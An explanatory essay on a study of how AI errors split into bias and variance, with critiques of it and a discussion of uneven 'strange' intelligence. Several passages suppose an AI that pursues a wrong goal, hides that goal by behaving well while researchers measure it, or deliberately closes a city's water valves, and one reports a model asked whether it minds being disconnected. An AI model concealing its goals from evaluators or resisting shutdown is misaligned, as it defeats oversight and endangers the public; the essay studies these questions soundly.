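| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

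The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence". It measures the kind of errors an AI makes, not their size, so the last AI in the table gets the highest possible score even though its doses are nearly right.

High variance corresponds fairly well to Agent D's behaviour. Bias is harder to interpret. Hägele and colleagues associate it with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, but an AI might also add 14 units every time because it has a false belief about chlorine, like Agent B, or because it repeats the same planning mistake. A low score therefore doesn't show that an AI has a goal of its own.

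### Testing language models

The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They gave the models difficult multiple-choice science questions, real software problems to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as how they felt about being switched off. They also tested Qwen3 on general knowledge. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model tested on it.

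For the science questions, the researchers had the Anthropic and OpenAI models estimate the probability that each option was right, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a guess. For the software problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Three versions of the calculation gave similar patterns on the multiple-choice questions.

When researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, it switched between the options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical. But if a model gives opposite answers about whether it minds being disconnected, neither answer is good evidence of a settled goal.

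### Longer reasoning

In all the main tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into those that came after more reasoning than usual and those that came after less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer-reasoning group.

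*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for this result. A short chain of reasoning might make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one could justify almost any of them. Answers would then vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions themselves, regardless of who answered them. The result would still matter to anyone relying on a model's answers, but it would reveal much less about the model itself.

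Letting models reason for longer didn't make them less consistent either. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, its accuracy improved, and for every model except Sonnet 4 the share of error from variance fell slightly. Perhaps the higher limit let the models catch some of their own mistakes. When a model reasons for unusually long within a given limit, it may instead be struggling with the question.

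### Larger models

The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed about the same or rose, but the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

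Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave mixed results. Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. RobertM, who criticised the paper on LessWrong, notes that Gemma 3 became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent on the hardest. He therefore objects that the paper's abstract emphasises settings where larger models were less consistent. In their own summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better.

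The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies that the smaller networks failed because they lacked the ability, and that nothing suggests they were aiming at a different point. If he is right, the experiment doesn't show how an AI with a wrong goal would change as it became more capable.

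### Combining answers

Averaging several of a model's answers made the result more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from statistical theory, while bias stayed the same. If the AI that chose doses of 10, 14, 10 and 14 averaged four independent runs each time, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, and the share of its error that comes from variance would fall from 50% to 20%.

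A superintelligence could use this method on itself by working through a problem many times and comparing the results. That would help with calculations but not with a mistake it makes every time. Hägele and colleagues note that correcting errors this way is often impossible when actions are irreversible. If it closed a city's valves, for example, the first attempt might already do the damage.

### Does a high share of variance mean less danger?

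Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The main objection is that variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the total error becomes tiny. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it almost always does what it aims to do. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A superintelligence could therefore be more "incoherent" than any person and still be far more reliable.

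The measure can also make deliberate harm look like an accident. Suppose an AI should always leave the valves open, but on one run in a hundred it decides to empty the city and skilfully closes them. If open counts as 0 and closed as 1, the average is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so 99% of the error comes from variance, even though the AI would be as purposeful as Agent A on that one run.

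Random behaviour isn't always a failure. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in some games is to vary one's moves unpredictably. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is consistent but easy to beat. This matters less for the study's tests, most of which had one right answer, but it makes the measure hard to apply to open-ended situations.

In a reply, the paper's team accepted some of these criticisms. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also acknowledged that they hadn't studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The team has since adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and limits its claims more clearly to the composition of errors.

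One commenter defends the study as a test of Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. An AI with excellent abilities and a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it would know the best way to achieve that goal. If powerful AIs' errors were mostly random, that would be some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. RobertM isn't persuaded, because an AI that was hiding its goal would behave well while researchers were measuring it. The few errors it made on their tests might be random even if it had a consistent wrong goal.

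The researchers also deliberately chose tasks with clear targets. They would expect a different result if developers trained a model towards a badly specified goal. As the model became more capable, its random errors would shrink and it would pursue the wrong goal more reliably, so bias would make up most of the remaining error. Their results therefore don't make a paperclip maximiser less likely if training rewards making paperclips.

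They also give a more theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning each step depends on its current state, and only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's argument that an equally small fraction produce grammatical English, yet language models do so because people train them to. Companies are now also training AIs to work steadily towards a goal over long tasks.

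That training seems to be having an effect. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at roughly three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, although a later correction lowered some of the report's estimates by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The main models that Hägele and colleagues tested came out earlier, in the first half of 2025. METR's figures suggest that newer models go wrong much less often on long tasks, but they don't show what share of the remaining errors is random.

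It would also help to know why the errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an AI might lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly because of its values. The post proposes reminding the AI of the relevant information just before it acts. If it then behaves well, it had probably lost track. If it still does harm after a reminder and a chance to ask questions, its values are a more likely cause. The post predicts that most of the errors come from losing track, but doesn't test this.

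### Strange intelligence

A mind can also make errors that look insane without being inconsistent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss programs that recognise objects in pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a usually accurate program will mislabel it. It might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that programs making mistakes like this were responding consistently to patterns in the pictures that people can't see. The finding counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs don't understand what they are classifying. By the previous study's measure, an error of this kind would be bias rather than variance, since the program would make it every time.

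Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre error seems to refute general intelligence only if we assume that all minds belong on a single scale. On such a scale, anything that mistook a strawberry for a poodle would have to rank far below us. But if intelligence consists of many separate abilities, the error shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too. In one familiar optical illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even after we have measured them. A machine that didn't share this illusion might find our mistake ridiculous, but it would be wrong to conclude that we lack general intelligence.

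This defence works for isolated errors, but a machine that made absurd mistakes in most of what it did would fail to achieve its goals, and so would not be very intelligent by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. They also warn against inferring general ability from brilliance at one kind of task. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests were made for people, and a high score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually come with a high score in humans.

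Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is more likely to have this uneven pattern of abilities than to surpass people in virtually every domain. They expect even the most capable systems to sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. An AI could run a city's water supply for years, better than any team of engineers, then shut it off because of a pattern in the sensor readings that no engineer would have noticed. It could make this mistake even if its earlier success came from real skill.
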